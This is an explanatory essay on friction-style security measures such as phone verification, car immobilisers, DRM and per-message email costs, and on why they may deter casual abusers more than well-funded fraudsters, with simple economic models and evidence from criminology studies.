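# Why effort-based barriers stop casual misuse but not high-stakes adversaries

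## What is an effort-based barrier, and whom is it meant to stop?

An effort-based barrier is a security measure that makes abusing a system take more time, money, skill or patience without making it impossible. Designers of online services often call it friction. Examples include the picture puzzle on a sign-up page, the waiting period before a large bank transfer, and the code a social network texts to anyone who opens an account. Banks, platforms and publishers widely use such measures against fraud, disinformation and copying. Critics have long objected that these measures stop only people with little to gain, and that those with much to gain often do the most harm.

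The text-message code illustrates both effects. According to Google's help page *Verify your account*, the company sometimes asks for a phone number before it opens an account, to confirm that the applicant is a real person, and limits how many accounts each number can create. A fifteen-year-old whose number has reached the limit might want one more account, under a false name, to spread a rumour about a classmate. Google advises people who reach the limit to use a friend's or relative's number, but many teenagers would drop the idea if they had to ask somebody who may well want to know what it is for.

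A well-funded fraud group that wants ten thousand accounts can pay to pass the same check. Grey-market vendors keep "farms" of thousands of SIM cards to receive the codes and sell access to each code separately. University of Cambridge researchers track these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. Their *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that over the year to July 2025, one verification cost on average $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Ten thousand American verifications would therefore cost about $2,600. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%, mostly because platforms have learned to block virtual numbers but struggle to tell a vendor's physical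 SIM card from an ordinary customer's. Even if the group paid for every failure at the worse rate, it would spend roughly $12,400. The Jerusalem Post quoted Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

European police shut down one such supplier in October 2025, seizing 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that hold many SIM cards at once) and 40,000 active cards. Fraudsters had used the service to set up almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. That is about 1,250 accounts per seized card, though the operators may have used many more cards over time. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so each platform's limit on its own sign-ups does little to limit the total number of accounts a card can be used to open. CyberScoop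 reported that investigators linked the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases, with losses of about $5.3 million in Austria alone.

### Terms

The teenager and the fraud group are near opposite ends of a range of attackers. The table names the two ends, the kinds of defence these attackers may face, and their goals.

| Term | Meaning | Example from fraud | Example from disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
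| Effort-based barrier (friction) | A measure that makes abuse cost more but leaves it possible | A text-message code at sign-up | A cap on how many groups can receive a forwarded message at once |
| Hard barrier | A measure that extra effort of the ordinary kind does not overcome | A login key that will not work on a fake site | A newspaper's digital signature, which an impostor cannot produce without the paper's secret key |
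| Chokepoint | A service or person that many abusers depend on and cannot easily replace | A bank that handles payments for many fraudulent shops | An advertising network that provides most of the income of many fabricated news sites |
| Casual abuser | Someone who misuses a system when it is easy and gives up at a small cost | A customer who opens a second account to claim a welcome discount twice | The teenager with the rumour |
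| High-stakes adversary | A person or organisation that expects to gain enough to invest heavily in getting past a barrier | A group that runs investment scams through thousands of accounts | A state agency that runs fake accounts before a foreign election |
| Stakes | What the abuser stands to gain | The money the group expects to take | Influence over a vote, or advertising income from angry readers |

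A security key is a hard barrier against phishing, in which a criminal lures the victim to an imitation of a real login page and collects whatever the victim types there. A text-message code doesn't prevent this, because the victim can type that in too and the criminal can pass it on within seconds. The key is a small device that answers a challenge from the website, and its answer is valid only for the site's true address, so an imitation page collects nothing the criminal can use, however much effort went into making it. Google credits recovery phone numbers with stopping bots and bulk phishing, but for attacks aimed at a particular person it recommends a programme that requires security keys, as PhoneArena reported. The key is hard only against phishing, and a thief can still steal the device or bribe someone who can reset the account.

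Something is a stronger chokepoint when its customers can't easily go elsewhere. Roozenbeek uses "choke point" for the phone number and SIM hardware that every fake account needs. A single vendor of numbers is a weaker candidate, since the Cambridge team identified seventeen such vendors.

An abuser's stakes may not match the harm they cause. Somebody who runs a page of invented health scares may earn a few hundred dollars from advertising while a reader stops taking a necessary medicine. The defender cares about the harm, but the stakes determine how much effort the abuser will put up with. Any claim that barriers fail where it matters most therefore has to connect the abuser's stakes to the harm.

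### The work factor

The effort needed to defeat a security mechanism is called its work factor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, recommends comparing this effort with the resources of a potential attacker. The tutorial lists eight design principles that textbooks still repeat. The work factor is one of two additional principles from physical security, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought applied only imperfectly to computers.

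A four-letter password has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, and might give up. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second. Whether the password is strong or weak therefore depends on who is attacking it.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the effort needed to defeat a computer mechanism often cannot be calculated the way it can for a password. Attackers often cannot get in by trying every possibility, so they wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Saltzer and Schroeder were even more critical of features that a user can deliberately bypass, which they wrote can prevent accidents but have little value as protection.

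Smith (2012), reviewing the list, found that most practitioners had since embraced the work factor. They ask for longer passwords and larger encryption keys because of it, and experience with other kinds of weakness has let them apply it more broadly. It is still hard to compare the effort that different attacks take. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but there is no obvious way to measure the effort of one against the other.

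Grey-market prices give a rough measure of what it costs to get past a phone check, because they reflect whatever route is cheapest at the time. That cost can change quickly. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) followed the trade in Google accounts for ten months, buying 4,695 of them and studying a random sample of 300,000 more with Google's help. Sellers got free numbers from internet telephone services and also used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, probably with paid workers entering the codes. Although the check looked the same to ordinary users throughout, prices across the market fell by 30 to 40% over the same period, until Google began to penalise verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most.

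### Safes and speedbumps

A defender who accepts that a barrier will eventually fail must still decide what it is for. In a 2004 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, *What is a Speedbump?*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten distinguished two answers. He had just attended a Harvard conference on digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts how customers can copy or use digital works they have received. Many participants liked "speedbump DRM", but they meant different things by it.

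Some people wanted DRM to keep a new film or song off file-sharing networks for perhaps three months, while it sold at a premium price. Felten replied that DRM used this way has to work like a safe, which must hold for a set time. Even the best office safes withstand a skilled safecracker only for hours. A safe that opens early has failed, and Felten thought DRM had a very poor record of holding long enough.

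A speedbump only makes one path less convenient than another and does not stop a determined driver. Felten's examples were measures that copyright owners already used, such as sending warnings to people who uploaded genuine copies and flooding file-sharing networks with fake ones, so that a user had to download several files to get a real one.

Felten thinks such barriers can make a significant difference if there is a really attractive legitimate alternative. The alternative matters because the barriers only add effort. Suppose finding a free copy of a song takes ten minutes, and fake files raise that to forty. If a shop sells the song for a dollar and buying it takes one minute, a fair number of people will now pay. If no shop sells it, people who want the song enough will spend the extra half hour.

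Readers of the post raised objections that apply beyond music. One said that most real speedbumps are in car parks and slow traffic without diverting it, so the metaphor would mislead people. Another argued that when there are many other roads, a bump on one only shifts the traffic, and that a large share of infringers were teenagers and students with no cash and lots of free time. They would rather spend an hour searching than pay a dollar. The same barrier can therefore deter some people much more than others, and a defender who judges it by a busy adult's patience will misjudge how long a bored fifteen-year-old will keep trying.

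Fraud is a harder problem. The teenager with the rumour can use an ordinary account instead and lose very little, but a group that sells fake investments has no lawful version of its business to fall back on. Unless its members take up other work, making fraud less convenient may only slow them down.

Slowing attackers down can still help. In *The Internet Needs More Friction*, written while he led product management at Jigsaw, a security unit within Google's parent company Alphabet, Kosslyn argued that friction adds delay, and that the delay reduces risk to the whole system. A mail service could hold back messages that might contain phishing links while software looks for patterns across many of them. A program that had spread to a tenth of a company's computers would need an administrator's approval before spreading to the rest. Both proposals depend on someone using the delay, which makes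 them closer to a safe that resists a break-in for only a short time. Felten went on to suggest rules for this sort of stopgap. Kosslyn also conceded that users will reject friction that gets in the way of their own goals.

### The argument in four premises

The objection to relying on effort-based barriers rests on four claims. They are separate, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

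1. A barrier raises the cost of abuse. The phone check did so at first by a wide margin. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, slides on the Google research, put phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times the price of others, at a time when sellers asked $8 for a thousand Yahoo accounts.

2. People abuse a system when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Someone with a one in ten chance of taking $1,000 has an expected gain of $100 and, on this premise, will spend anything up to $100 on the attempt. The Cambridge figures fit the picture of buyers who pay more when they have more to gain. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where a visible phone number gives away the country and the buyer needs a local one. The team found no such link on Facebook or Instagram.

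3. Those with more to gain tend to do more harm and have more resources. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, ranked attackers from people who blunder in by accident up to nation-states, and noted that specialists generally consider the better-resourced ones more dangerous. Well-resourced attackers also go after valuable targets. Schneider allowed that passion can substitute for funding, so an obsessive with no money may belong near the top. Organised fraud certainly operates at scale: a joint operation against West African scammers in October 2026 led to 28 arrests and the removal of over 3.7 million fraudulent accounts, as reported by Starks (2026), in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*.

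4. A bypass found by the able can reach everyone else. A bypass is any way of getting past or around a barrier. Devising one may take rare expertise, but Schneider pointed out that its inventor can then package it so that virtually anyone can use it. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow made this the main technical charge against speedbumps in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, a lecture to the company's researchers in 2004: an ordinary user has no need to break the copy protection, only to search for a copy that someone cleverer has already unlocked.

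If people weigh expected gain against effort, every barrier has a motivation threshold, the expected gain above which an abuser will make the effort required. The barrier deters only abusers below that threshold. If those above it also tend to do more harm, the share of harm prevented is smaller than the share of abusers deterred. The difference is much larger where a few organisations do most of the damage, so a platform can turn away most abusers and still leave most of the harm in place. If bypasses spread, getting past the barrier takes everyone less effort, the threshold drops, and some casual abusers return.

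## Why can a barrier stop most abusers but little of the harm?

Premise 2 is that people abuse a system when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Its best-known form is in the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats offenders as people who choose crime when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money, after allowing for the risk of punishment. Criminologists who study how to make crime harder start from much the same idea. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) defines a crime opportunity as any situation in which an offender perceives more benefit than cost.

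Applied to a barrier, the rule is that an abuser acts if

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from succeeding, and c is the cost of trying, including any punishment the abuser expects. Dividing both sides by p gives the motivation threshold, c/p. If an attempt costs $200 and one in five succeeds, the threshold is $1,000. Somebody who hopes to take $500 stays away and somebody who hopes to take $50,000 goes ahead.

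A defender can raise the threshold by increasing the cost or by reducing the chance of success. Either doubling the cost to $400 or halving the chance to one in ten raises it to $2,000. But a higher cost only reduces the profit of the people who still try, while a lower chance of success makes more of them fail.

### A thousand abusers

How much harm a barrier prevents depends on how unequal the abusers' gains are. Suppose 1,000 people abuse a payment service, at a cost of $100 each. Everyone who pays the cost succeeds, and the victims lose exactly what the abusers gain. The service then adds checks that raise the cost to $1,000. If every abuser stood to gain $500, the checks would stop all of them.

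Now suppose the gains are very unequal. Economists often describe such cases with a Pareto distribution. Here the share of abusers who gain more than $x is (100/x)^a, and a smaller exponent a means greater inequality. With a = 1.16, about 7% of the abusers gain more than $1,000 and about 0.5% gain more than $10,000.

After the service adds the checks, 931 of the 1,000 abusers give up and 69 carry on. In a Pareto distribution the average gain is a/(a − 1) times the smallest, which is 7.25 times here. The original thousand therefore gained $725 each on average, or $725,000 in total. The 69 who remain all gain at least $1,000, so their average is $7,250 and their total is about $502,000. The checks stop 93% of the abusers but prevent only 31% of the losses, because those who gave up were taking an average of only about $240 each.

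In general, raising the required effort from c₀ to c₁ deters a share 1 − (c₀/c₁)^a of the abusers and prevents a share 1 − (c₀/c₁)^(a − 1) of the harm. The exponents differ by one because the abusers who remain gain c₁/c₀ times as much on average as the original group. The formula for harm holds only if a is greater than 1. The table gives the results for a tenfold increase in effort.

| Exponent a | Share of all gains that go to the top fifth of abusers | Abusers deterred | Harm prevented |
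|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 80% | 93% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 97% | 68% |
| 2 | 45% | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% | 99% |

The objection to effort-based barriers therefore holds only if the distribution of gains has a heavy tail, meaning that very large gains are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. With a = 2, a defender who dismissed the checks as a nuisance would give up a 90% reduction in harm. With a = 1.16, preventing 90% of the harm by cost alone would require raising the cost by a factor of about 1.8 million, from $100 to $178 million.

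It is hard to say which row describes fraud. Farrell notes that a small proportion of targets, places and victims always accounts for much of crime. But the model depends on how much each offender takes, which victims' reports seldom reveal. The SIM farm that European police closed in 2025 had links to more than 3,200 fraud cases, which a count of victims would record as that many separate losses. Police records of convicted fraudsters will make the gains look more equal than they are if the few largest groups are never caught. Exponents of 1.16 and 2 both seem plausible for fraud, and the same barrier would prevent 31% of the harm with the first and 90% with the second.

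The example also assumes that everyone who pays gets through. Suppose the checks raise the cost to $1,000 and also make half of all attempts fail. The threshold is then $2,000, only 31 people still try, and losses fall by 69% to about $225,000, even with a = 1.16. A barrier that sometimes stops well-funded attackers can be much more useful than one that only raises their costs.

### Small obstacles

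Premise 2 also assumes that people weigh effort against reward sensibly, but small obstacles often put many people off more than the effort justifies. In *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2009) gave the example of an $800 television with a $200 rebate. Companies can rely on many customers never sending in the form. If the form takes an hour, a customer who doesn't send it is acting as if that hour were worth more than $200, which for most people it isn't.

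Alexander's main example was the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Alexander got around it in an internet café with a free proxy, a service that fetches blocked pages for the user, and wrote that Chinese users had dozens of ways to do the same. Alexander thinks the system works anyway because it discourages casual exploration. People who bother to get past it mostly distrust the government already and know roughly what they will find on the foreign sites.

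Most of this evidence is anecdotal. The one experiment Alexander cites, by Prelec and Simester, found that people in an auction bid twice as much for the same prize when they paid by credit card instead of cash. The effect is large for a small difference in convenience, but the experiment concerns shopping, and bids may also have been higher because credit lets people spend money they don't have yet.

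If Alexander is right, the model underestimates how many casual abusers a barrier stops. Suppose the $1,000 checks are so tedious that everyone who would gain less than $10,000 gives up. With a = 1.16, the harm prevented rises from 31% to 52%, but the five or so abusers left of the original thousand still cause nearly half of the original harm.

High-stakes adversaries are also the people least likely to find the checks tedious. A fraud group can pay somebody to fill in forms all day, as sellers of phone-verified accounts probably did when they needed codes typed in. An employee paid per form has no reason to put it off. Irrational reluctance to complete the checks probably protects a system much better against individuals acting on impulse than against organisations.

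In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) extends the idea by ranking activities on a scale from happening by default, through easy and annoying, to practically impossible. The main example is sports gambling in the United States, which went from annoying to easy when betting apps spread, and participation rose sharply. Mowshowitz would keep gambling legal but move it back to physical premises, and doesn't mind if determined gamblers get round this with technical tricks.

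The gambling example isn't a clean test of convenience, because the law also changed and advertising was suddenly everywhere. But Mowshowitz points out that when antisocial behaviour becomes easy, people may take a long time to notice and adjust, and then norms can change quickly. The number of potential abusers therefore isn't fixed, which the thousand-abuser example leaves out. A platform that removed its sign-up checks might see little change in the first few months and wrongly conclude that the checks had never prevented much abuse.

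### Grave harm for little gain

Sexual deepfake apps are a counterexample to premise 3, which says that those with more to gain tend to do more harm. A pupil uploads an ordinary photograph of a classmate, receives a fake nude image within a minute and sends it to friends. The pupil gains a few laughs and might well have dropped the idea if it had taken an evening's work with photo-editing software. The classmate may suffer for years, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

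The model can account for this by separating harm from gain. If each abuser does the same amount of harm, whatever they gain from it, the share of harm prevented equals the share of abusers deterred. With a = 1.16, a tenfold rise in the effort required then prevents 93% of the harm instead of 31%. If an abuser who gains a hundred times as much does ten times the harm, the figure is 78%. Very unequal gains therefore make a barrier fail only if harm also rises steeply with gain.

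App stores can remove these apps, search engines can stop listing them, and general-purpose image generators can refuse such requests. A blackmailer or a vengeful former partner may still find software and learn to run it at home. Most pupils who would have tried the app out of curiosity or spite probably won't go to that trouble, and they can do as much damage to a victim as the blackmailer. The fifteen-year-old from the previous section who wants to spread a rumour is a similar case.

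The seller of the app has much more to gain than its users. A seller who earns subscription fees from thousands of customers will go to a lot of trouble to get a banned app back into a store under a new name. If that succeeds, the task takes users one minute again. Friction works well here only while nobody with a commercial interest removes it for users.

### Car thieves

Car theft is one of the few cases that show how one barrier affected both casual and professional offenders. An immobiliser stops an engine from starting unless a small transmitter in the key sends the correct code. This prevents hot-wiring, in which a thief starts the car by connecting wires behind the ignition lock. Brown (2013) explains in *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* that immobilisers work mainly by increasing the effort of stealing a car. A thief can still burgle a house for the keys,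 threaten the driver or take the car away on a truck.

The European Union required immobilisers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule as a natural experiment in the Netherlands, where the share of new cars with the device rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998. They followed thefts of 24 models from 1995 to 2008. Each model got the device as standard in a particular year, so they could compare the same model with and without it, adjusting for the car's age and overall changes in theft.

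Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the engine immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%, while the risk for older cars without it rose by 26%, leaving a net reduction of 46%. Both reductions are somewhat overstated because they read changes in the logarithm of the theft rate directly as percentages. A coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 51%, and −0.46 means a fall of 37%. The version published three years later, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), put the net reduction at 40%. It calculated that preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, a total of about €1,700.

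A 40% reduction is a large effect for a cheap device. The 2013 estimates, converted into true percentages, show a much larger reduction for cheap cars than for expensive ones.

| Type of car | Coefficient | Fall in theft after displacement |
|---|---|---|
| City car | −0.68 | 49% |
| Economy | −0.75 | 53% |
| Compact | −0.34 | 29% |
| Mid-size | −0.31 | 27% |
| Executive | −0.16 | 15% |

Van Ours and Vollaard connect this pattern with police investigators' accounts. People who want a joyride, or a way home after a night out, tend to take cheap cars parked in the street. Professionals who steal cars for resale or parts are less interested in the cheapest models. The figure for executive cars is based on only two models, the Mercedes E-Class and the BMW 5 Series, and is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

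A rough calculation shows how this affects the total value of stolen cars. Before the device became standard, thieves took new executive cars, which cost about €50,000, at roughly four times the rate of new city cars, which cost about €10,000. City cars outsold executive cars by about three to two, so for every 30 thefts of city cars there would be about 80 of executive cars. If thefts of city cars fell by 49% and thefts of executive cars by 15%, the total number would drop by 24% and the total value by 17%. Value would fall less than number, as critics of effort-based barriers expect, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 93% and 31% in the Pareto example. Car prices vary much less than the gains from fraud may, since even a very good thief can't steal a car worth a thousand ordinary ones.

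Other countries' records also suggest that immobilisers worked better against casual thieves. Researchers usually separate temporary thefts, in which the owner gets the car back, from permanent ones, in which it disappears. Brown (2004) studied British thefts from 1998 to 2001 in *Effectiveness of Electronic Immobilization* and concluded that immobilisers had reduced joyriding, but that professionals might already have found ways round them. Brown also reports an analysis of Western Australia, which estimated that thefts fell by 8% a year when the state made immobilisers compulsory and attributed this to fewer temporary thefts.

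The mix of car thieves can vary within a few dozen miles. Plouffe and Sampson, in Maxfield and Clarke's edited collection *Understanding and Preventing Car Theft*, describe Chula Vista, a Californian city ten minutes from the Mexican border, where export was a primary motive for theft. Cities further north in the same county mainly had joyriders and people who needed transport. The same anti-theft device would probably prevent a smaller share of thefts in Chula Vista than in those cities.

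The quality of the barrier also matters. In Australia in 2000, thieves took 29.0 of every 10,000 cars whose immobilisers met the national standard, 47.8 of every 10,000 with no immobiliser, and 52.8 of every 10,000 whose immobilisers did not meet the standard. The groups were not strictly comparable, as Brown warns of such studies, but there is no sign that the substandard immobilisers reduced theft.

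Farrell thinks the Dutch study by van Ours and Vollaard greatly underestimates the effect of immobilisers. Its data begin in 1995, when some of the cars most at risk already had immobilisers, and leave out sports and luxury cars. In the United States, manufacturers began fitting security improvements to high-risk models in the late 1980s. Farrell found that theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched control group, and credits the device with the entire long decline in American car theft. If so, it must have stopped many thieves who stole for money. Yet Farrell reports that in Britain temporary theft largely disappeared while permanent theft did not.

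The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, was more cautious. Its report *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) tentatively attributed between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle thefts in England and Wales to immobilisers. Thefts had started falling in 1993, when only about one car in twenty had an immobiliser, and at first they fell for cars both with and without good security. Burglary fell at about the same time. Farrell replies that manufacturers had already protected many of the cars that thieves most wanted. Even on the Home Office's lower estimate, immobilisers prevented a great many crimes, although a thief could avoid them by stealing the key.

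Part of the explanation may be that the immobiliser nearly ruled out hot-wiring, rather than just making it take more effort. Van Ours and Vollaard cite reports that a device meeting the EU standard was close to impossible to defeat in its first years, so a thief who only knew how to hot-wire a car would fail however long he tried. Thieves took about ten years to learn to reprogram a car's electronics, which required technical knowledge and preparation, at least until bypass tools became easy to buy.

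Some of the car thieves who continued became more dangerous. Morgan and colleagues found that better car security deterred all but the most committed offenders, and that some of those who remained turned to robbery or to burgling homes for car keys. Having a burglar in the house at night is considerably worse than having a car stolen. Counting thefts or adding up the value of the cars misses this increase in harm.

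### Displacement

The move from hot-wiring to burglary is an example of displacement, where abusers switch to another target, method or place when a barrier makes their first choice harder. Critics of crime prevention often assume that displacement cancels most of the benefit. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested this by reviewing 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in particular situations.

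The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to other targets, places, times, methods or types of crime. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of them. In 27% they found the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits: protection spread to things the measure did not cover. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original gain.

These percentages are only a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each observation was consistent with displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's data note, *Appendix A*. Many of the original studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and most did not allow comparing the displacement with the gain. The percentages also count observations, not crimes. If a hundred teenagers give up and one gang moves to a richer target, a method that counts people will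 miss most of what happened.

Barriers can also protect targets that don't have them when offenders can't tell which ones do. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves can't see which cars have it, so every car becomes a slightly worse target, including those without it. Immobilisers are also invisible from the street, but thieves can guess from a car's age whether it has one. In the Dutch data, the last cars built without immobilisers had lower theft rates than older unprotected cars, perhaps because they looked like the protected ones. That is weak evidence, and Morgan and colleagues report that a later version of the Dutch study tested for such a benefit and found none.

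Displacement also differed between types of thief. A joyrider who couldn't start a new car could take an old one, and old cars remained plentiful for years. Once every new car had an immobiliser, a professional who wanted a nearly new car to sell had to find another method or another trade. Casual thieves may therefore account for much of the shift to older cars, and committed thieves for the shift to burglary and robbery.

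How much harm a barrier prevents depends heavily on how many targets remain unprotected. Morgan and colleagues studied seven countries, counting Scotland separately from England and Wales, and found that recorded car thefts fell in all of them in the five years after about half of all cars had immobilisers. The falls ranged from 34% in the United States to 46% in Australia and Canada. In the previous five years, the changes had ranged from a 33% fall to a 9% rise. Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, and Morgan and colleagues think that displacement and other pressures on crime outweighed the early benefit while so many cars remained unprotected. West Germany had avoided this problem in the 1960s by requiring steering locks on all cars at once, old and new, and thefts dropped immediately.

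Motorcycles remained an easier target. Two people can lift one into a van without starting the engine, so an immobiliser protects it much less than it protects a car. In England and Wales, motorcycle thefts stayed fairly stable after 1999 while car thefts fell sharply. By 2015, thefts of motorcycles and scooters were the main reason total vehicle thefts had begun to rise again.

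## What happens when one bypass can serve everyone?

A thief who wants to reprogram a car's electronics can spend months studying how they work or buy a device from somebody who already has. The inventor has to develop the bypass only once, and others can then reuse it. Each theft still requires finding a suitable car and getting into it.

If a bypass costs F to create, people use it n times, and each use costs a further c, then the average cost per use is

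F/n + c

Suppose it takes $50,000 of expert work to get round a platform's sign-up checks. That is far too expensive for somebody who wants a single account, but spread over a million accounts it adds five cents to each. Doubling the cost of developing the bypass would add just another five cents per account. The defender can raise the attacker's costs more by adding a dollar to the cost of each sign-up, because the attacker pays that dollar for every account.

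How much abusers pay depends on who controls the bypass. In the earlier example, a thousand abusers had very unequal gains (a = 1.16), and new checks raised the cost of an attempt from $100 to $1,000. Suppose a programmer then spends $40,000 on a tool that defeats those checks.

| How abusers get the tool | Cost of an attempt | Abusers deterred | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no tool | $1,000 | 93% | 31% |
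| A single seller charges $625 | $725 | 90% | 27% |
| Rivals copy it and the price falls to $100 | $200 | 55% | 10% |
| Somebody gives it away | $100 | 0% | 0% |

A seller without competitors would earn the most by charging about $625, and at that price the barrier works almost as well as before, but once the tool is free, the barrier has no effect. Premise 4, that a bypass found by capable people can reach everyone else, therefore depends on the price of the bypass as well as on whether it exists.

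### Break once, break everywhere

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers set out a theory of how copied music, films and software spread. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share such works, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

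1. Some users will have any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

The theory covers works sold to thousands or millions of more or less anonymous customers. It leaves out military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have few holders.

A copying network also needs five things, which friends swapping tapes and the file-sharing service Napster supplied in different ways.

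| What the network needs | Friends swapping tapes and floppy discs | Napster, from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to put new works in | Weak copy protection or none | Users copied CDs onto their computers |
| A way to carry copies | By hand or by post | The internet |
| Devices that play them | Tape players and home computers | Home computers |
| A way to search | Asking around | A central index that Napster ran |
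| Storage | Tapes and discs | Users' own hard disks |

Copy protection tries to cut off the supply of new works, but lawyers had more success against search. A court ordered Napster to block certain queries and then to police its whole network, and Napster lost users as its index shrank. Its successor, Gnutella, had no central index to serve as a chokepoint, but most of its users downloaded files without sharing any. A small number of machines therefore supplied most of the material, and copyright owners could pursue the people who ran them.

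Biddle and colleagues also distinguished protection systems by what happens after somebody breaks one copy. A system is weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if the same method works on every other copy, and strong if each copy has to be broken separately. DVD encryption was their standard example of a weak system. Satellite television has a similar problem, because a broadcaster may send the same decryption key to millions of homes. Broadcasters change the key every few seconds, but a subscriber who could pass on each new key quickly enough would unlock the channel for everybody. The potential loss grows with the number of customers who share a key.

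Forcing attackers to break each device or account separately protects bank accounts much better than songs. Even if every music player needs a separate break, one person can break one player and release the unlocked song, and nobody else has to break anything. A criminal who gets into one customer's bank account can take that customer's money but still has to break into the next account, so the defence can protect most customers even if a few lose everything.

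Biddle and colleagues thought weak protection could still succeed if copies spread slowly. They wrote that even weak systems are "highly effective" among "isolated small worlds", groups of people who share only with each other. Suppose one person in a thousand can unlock a game and everyone shares only within a group of thirty friends. About 97% of the groups then have nobody who can unlock it, so their members never get a copy. If all users can share instantly with each other, everybody gets a copy, however sophisticated the protection is.

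Real groups overlap, so a student who belongs to a family, a hall of residence and perhaps a workplace can carry a copy from one to another. Biddle and colleagues predicted that if the law shut down the global networks, students would share within such groups, and a few enthusiasts would move popular works between them. They expected obscure works to spread less well. When groups are neither completely isolated nor able to share instantly, the outcome depends on how fast copies spread, which Biddle and colleagues thought researchers should measure. A publisher who needs only three months of protection, like those in Felten's comparison with a safe, may do well if copies take four months to spread.

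### A charge on every attempt

Raising the cost per attempt affects a different set of attackers. At five cents per attempt, someone who sends ten million messages would pay $500,000, which would wipe out the business if each message earns a cent. A fraudster who makes 50 carefully researched approaches would pay $2.50, which would hardly matter if each approach has a one in fifty chance of taking $10,000.

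Mass senders can earn far less than a cent per message. Researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email, and watched its pharmacy advertisements for 26 days. According to Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam*, almost 350 million messages led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or about 0.0008 cents per message. A charge of five cents per message would have cost the senders about $17.5 million.

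Spam is an exception to the claim that barriers fail against those with the most to gain. The motivation threshold applies to each attempt, and a large operation may have very little at stake in any one of them. A small charge that made spam unprofitable could also prevent a great deal of harm. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of roughly $100 of harm to every dollar of revenue.

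Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research based a general account of online crime on this difference in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost, as with junk email or a virus that spreads by itself. In a targeted attack, each victim takes separate effort, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost. In the formula, c is close to zero for a scalable attack.

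Herley used the Storm figures to compare mass attacks with attacks on one person at a time. If the Storm campaign only broke even, it cost about $2,800 to reach 350 million people. An attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the minimum wage, would reach 386 people for the same money. Even a little personal detail is usually too expensive for a mass sender. In one experiment, personalised phishing messages fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%, a 4.5-fold improvement. With an improvement that large, personalising the Storm messages would have paid off only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each message.

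Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that an attack is not scalable if anything it requires, not just money, rises in proportion to the number of victims. For example, many operating systems shuffle where a program's parts sit in memory each time it runs, so an attack that relies on a part's location on one machine will probably fail on the next. The attacker has to guess again for each victim, which makes a system that was weak against "break once, break everywhere" much stronger.

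### Proof-of-work for email

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) is the best-known attempt to make every message require computing time. Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle. In the paper's example, this takes ten seconds, and the recipient's computer can check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a computer running all day could send only 8,640 messages.

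Dwork and Naor required that solving a thousand puzzles together take about a thousand times as much work as solving one. Otherwise a bulk sender could do the hard work once instead of for every message. They warned against one candidate type of puzzle because a sender with some preparation and a moderate amount of storage could solve each puzzle much faster. They also tied each puzzle to the message, the time and the recipient so that a sender couldn't use the same answer twice. People could exempt their regular correspondents from the puzzles, and legitimate bulk senders could pay a fee instead.

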